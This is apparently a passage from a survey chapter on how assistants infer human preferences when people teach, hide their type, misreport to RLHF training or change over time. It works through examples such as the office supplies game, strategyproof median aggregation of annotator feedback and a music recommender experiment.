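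Their leader doesn't need to know the exact reward, since many errors in the estimate don't change which policy is best. It does need to know which features might matter to the follower, and the follower must respond to each policy according to the exponential model of noisy choice. Bergerault and colleagues also exclude the case where the follower's behaviour is completely independent of its reward, because the leader could then learn nothing about the reward from that behaviour. In the shelf example, this would exclude the person whose pointing is a ritual. Changing the situation can therefore reveal what people want if the learner assumes that they act on it, but the learner needs other evidence for that assumption.

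## When people adapt to the assistant or change type

Most of the methods so far assume that a person's policy stays fixed. People may change how they act once they know how an assistant uses its observations of them. Someone who wants help may exaggerate their behaviour to make their wishes obvious, while someone who distrusts the assistant may hide them. A model that fitted people well before the assistant was introduced can therefore fail afterwards, even if nobody's wishes have changed.

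### Performing a task and teaching it

The person who is best at a task is not always the best at teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an office supplies game, in which the person makes two items before the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49, a staple is worth 1 − θ = 0.51. A person who ignores the robot then makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.

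Suppose the robot expects people to act this way and starts with all values of θ equally likely. If the person makes two staples, the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that θ was exactly 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would therefore have gained 4.1 by giving up 0.02.

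The same reasoning works for other values of θ. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so making one of each is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below about 0.554. A robot that expects this teaching still estimates θ at 0.5 on average after seeing one of each, so it makes 50 of each, and neither player can gain by changing policy.

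Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared performing with teaching in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot used inverse reinforcement learning to infer which places were valuable. In their example, the performer went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, robots that learned from teachers lost less reward when they later acted alone than robots that learned from performers.

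How much a teacher can convey depends on the robot's model of human behaviour. A robot that treats behaviour as independent of preferences learns nothing from demonstrations. If it expects perfect choices, many rewards would lead to the same path, and the teacher can't show which is right. The robot did best when it expected people to be good but imperfect at choosing.

### Settling the goal in one action

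In some games, a single action can fully reveal the person's type to the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a block-building example in which the person adds a block and then the robot adds another. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the score, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

Imagine a naive robot that expects people to perform the task as if alone, and that sometimes makes mistakes. Let x be the chance that it adds a side block after the person does, and y the chance that it adds a top block after the person does. The person's expected rewards are:

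| Person's move | Wants the first shape | Wants the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

Someone who wants the first shape should choose the side. Someone who wants the second should choose the top if x is greater than y, which is true here because a top block rules out the first shape for the naive robot, while a side block leaves both shapes possible. The two goals now lead to different moves, so a cleverer robot that follows this reasoning can infer the goal from a single block.

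The result requires two conditions. The best signals for different goals must not overlap, so there must be at least as many signals as goals. Signalling must also be free, in the sense that the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along. The office supplies game fails both conditions, because it has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ and some signals cost the person reward. Where both conditions hold, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game. Their algorithm checks the conditions as it goes:

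1. Work out how a person pursuing each goal would act alone.
2. Work out how the naive robot would respond to each action, including its occasional mistakes.
3. For each goal, find the actions that earn the most given those responses.
4. If two goals share an action, or a signal costs reward, report failure. Otherwise, use the resulting code.

The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

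Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block example, without human participants. Their guarantee applies to people who almost always choose the better action, and the difference between x and y can be small. If the robot starts 10% confident in the first shape, and the naive robot it imagines assumes people have a reliability β of 1, then x is about 22% and y about 12%. After a side block, the cleverer robot's confidence in the first shape rises to 14% if the person's actual β is 1, 48% if it is 10 and 86% if it is 20. The naive robot's confidence never exceeds 18%, whatever β it assumes.

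### Do people teach?

The idea of a robot that interprets a person's actions as teaching comes from human conversation. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) compares the robot to a listener who assumes that a speaker chose their words to be informative. Whether people choose their actions to inform robots in the same way is an empirical question.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each participant moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Some colours were safe and others deducted points. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that someone would learn from their demonstration and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours or to loop over safe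 tiles repeatedly. A model of teaching fitted 70% of the teachers better than a model of performing the task, and the performance model was the better fit for about 90% of the first group.

So people do teach, but not all of them do it as the theory expects. A robot that expects teaching can then draw conclusions that are too strong. In the block example, suppose 10% of people want the first shape, the robot knows this, and people who merely perform the task choose at random between equally good moves. The average rewards are:

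| | Robot expects performance | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 1.8 | 2 |
| Person merely performs | 1.8 | 1.1 |

A robot that expects people to teach gains 0.2 if they do and loses 0.7 if they don't, so this expectation helps on average only if more than 78% of people teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, mistaking a performer for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a performer. A robot that expects a performer does at least as well with a teacher as with a performer, because teaching is by definition an improvement for that robot. A robot that expects a performer also does at least as well with a performer as a robot that expects a teacher, because its policy is the best response to a performer. Together, these two comparisons give the result. A third comparison shows that a teacher paired with a robot that expects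 a teacher does best of all.

With human data, the robot that expects teaching inferred the goal slightly less accurately than the simpler robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A mixture of teachers and performers explains only part of this. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have been higher than the simpler robot's. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

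Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan show that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their example, one model assigns the recorded actions four times the probability that another does, but assigns a lower probability to the true types when Bayes' rule is applied. The example also depends on the robot wrongly assuming that two types are equally common, when one is twice as common in the data. The less predictive model's errors happen to offset this mistake.

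Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different defence of the robot that expects teaching. It responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. This benefit does not show in the average rewards in the block example, because only the few people who want the first shape need the extra control.

### Hiding a type

People have no reason to mislead an assistant that shares their reward, but they may have one if the assistant works for a shop and might use what it learns against them. Game theorists call behaviour separating if each type acts differently and pooling if all types act alike.

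Suppose keen customers value an item at 10 and casual customers value it at 6. Both can point at it immediately or browse first. Browsing first lowers keen customers' payoff by 1 because they are impatient, while pointing immediately lowers casual customers' payoff by 1 because they dislike being rushed. The shop charges everyone 4 at first, but later charges 8 to anyone who points immediately.

| Customer and action | Payoff when everyone pays 4 | Payoff when pointing immediately costs 8 |
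|---|---|---|
| Keen, points immediately | 6 | 2 |
| Keen, browses first | 5 | 5 |
| Casual, points immediately | 1 | −3 |
| Casual, browses first | 2 | 2 |

When everyone pays the same price, keen customers point and casual ones browse, so their behaviour is separating. Once keen customers expect pointing to add more than 1 to the price, they browse too, and the behaviour becomes pooling. The shop can therefore exploit only a little of what it learns before keen customers stop revealing their type.

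A model fitted to the old records would now classify every keen customer as casual. A model fitted only to the new records would predict that all customers browse, as under a type-independent policy. But if the shop dropped the extra charge, keen customers would start pointing again. So whether people act on their type isn't always fixed and can depend on how the assistant responds to them.

### Strategic and careless feedback

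People who supply feedback for training language models may also have reasons to misreport their preferences. In the earlier Borda count example, 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, so B scores highest if everyone is honest. If the first group instead reports A, C, B, then its first choice, A, scores highest. If the second group retaliates by reporting C, B, A, then C scores highest, even though everyone prefers B to C.

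*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting. It shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, really cares about.

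Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can earn as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either always select one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options, so the result can leave out most of what people want.

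They avoid this result by using medians and assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Suppose five annotators would like answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 words. A developer who takes the average will train the model to write 400 words, but the last annotator can raise that to the 1,000 they want by claiming to want 4,000. If the developer takes the median instead, the model will be trained to write 300 words however much that annotator exaggerates.

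The actual method applies this idea to estimated preferences, with a cautious allowance for error, and is only approximately strategyproof. If the comparisons are varied enough, the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. Adding annotators makes the median more representative but also enlarges the part of the guarantee that covers estimation errors, so each annotator must supply more comparisons to compensate.

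Carelessness is a separate problem, because a company can't see how much effort an annotator puts in. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies payments based on questions that can reveal carelessness. Suppose the company mixes in ten questions whose answers it already knows, and pays a bonus for at least eight correct answers. A careful annotator who is right 95% of the time earns the bonus with probability 99%, while someone who guesses between two answers earns it only about 5% of the time. Being careful is then worthwhile if the annotator values the effort saved by guessing at less than about 93% of the bonus.

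This shows that the annotator was careful on questions with known answers, but a question about taste has no correct answer to check against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods that pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest pays for agreement, which can cause the pooling a developer wants to avoid. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and everyone knows it, someone in the minority earns more by giving the majority's answer. Annotators could also agree every time by always choosing the first response without reading either.

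Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model both effort and honesty in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, and propose a new payment scheme based on agreement between peers. They list three properties such a scheme should have, including one meant to address uninformed agreement, but so far they only "hope to prove" that theirs has them. Payments are also hard to use with the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that contracts and test questions are infeasible for anonymous chatbot users. It instead uses differences in performance between models to weight each user's comparisons.

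### Steering a recommender

There is good laboratory evidence that people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm learns. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it, and their analysis included 657 of them. They told a random half that the player would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new.

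The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain differences between the groups. People who thought likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons about 1.9 times as much as those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations also changed people's behaviour on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue that this second effect makes it unlikely that participants were mainly trying to please the experimenters.

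In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported steering algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored songs they liked, to avoid hearing too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. People do some of this to teach the algorithm and some to hide things from it, and an algorithm that treats each click as a plain sign of preference will infer the wrong preferences in both cases. The experiment involved two five-minute sessions on an artificial player, so it can't show how large the effect is on a commercial service. But it shows that the same preferences can produce different behaviour when people hold different beliefs about the algorithm.

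### When the type itself changes

A person's type can also change while they work with an assistant. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) models people whose fatigue or trust varies during a task. As in the type-based methods described earlier, the robot updates a probability for each type, but it also allows for the type to change between steps.

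Suppose that at each step a fresh worker becomes tired with probability 0.1, and a tired one recovers with probability 0.2. Fresh workers pause 10% of the time and tired ones 70%. If the robot starts out certain that the worker is fresh, one pause raises the probability that the worker is tired to 44%, and a second pause raises it to 83%. One step of normal work then lowers it to 41%. A robot that assumed that types never change would have stayed certain that the worker was fresh.

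Sengadu Suresh's *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method and its tests in detail. The method learns a reward from demonstrations by a team. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the team's behaviour from that of the policies being trained, taking into account each member's beliefs about the other's type. The policies then receive more reward the more closely their behaviour resembles the team's, and the two steps alternate.

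The task was to sort onions on a conveyor belt. In simulation, teams using the method sorted an average of 56 onions per episode, compared with 45 for a version that ignored types and 64 for the expert demonstrators. The robot learned to speed up when its partner was tired. Five people then worked with a real robot arm for six rounds each, and sorted faster on average when the robot took fatigue into account.

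These results show that responding to fatigue is useful, but they don't show that a robot can detect it from ordinary behaviour. Sengadu Suresh used the true types from the simulator to train the part of the system that tracks types, and people in the robot test signalled their fatigue with a thumbs-down. The formal model in the thesis also assumes that types change for outside reasons. This may be reasonable for fatigue, but people's trust in a robot surely depends on what the robot does.

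### Drift, learning and habit

If behaviour changes gradually and nobody signals why, the cause may be a drift in what people want, learning about the assistant, or a growing habit. Suppose again that people point left 90% of the time if they want the left item and 15% of the time if they want the right one. Over a month, the share of left-pointing rises from 60% to 75%. This could mean that the share of people who want the left item has risen from 60% to 80%. Or wishes may be unchanged, and people who want the right item may now point left 52.5% of the time out of habit.

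An assistant that copies the pointing will fetch the wanted item 89% of the time if wishes have drifted, but only 73% of the time if a habit has formed. Following individuals over time doesn't show which has happened, because a permanent type could include a complete schedule of future wishes.

A developer can learn more about what changed by assigning some people a goal at the start of the month and again at the end. If people sent for the right-hand item still point left 15% of the time, people's own wishes have probably changed. If they now point left 52.5% of the time, their way of pointing has changed. This assumes that any new habit carries over to assigned goals.

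The developer can't tell from assigned goals whether a change in pointing came from habit or from learning about the assistant. To test this, the developer could tell a random half of users that the assistant will start using their pointing differently, as Cen and colleagues did with their music player. A difference between the groups would show that expectations about the assistant affect behaviour. No difference would make habit more plausible, but users may also have ignored or disbelieved the announcement.
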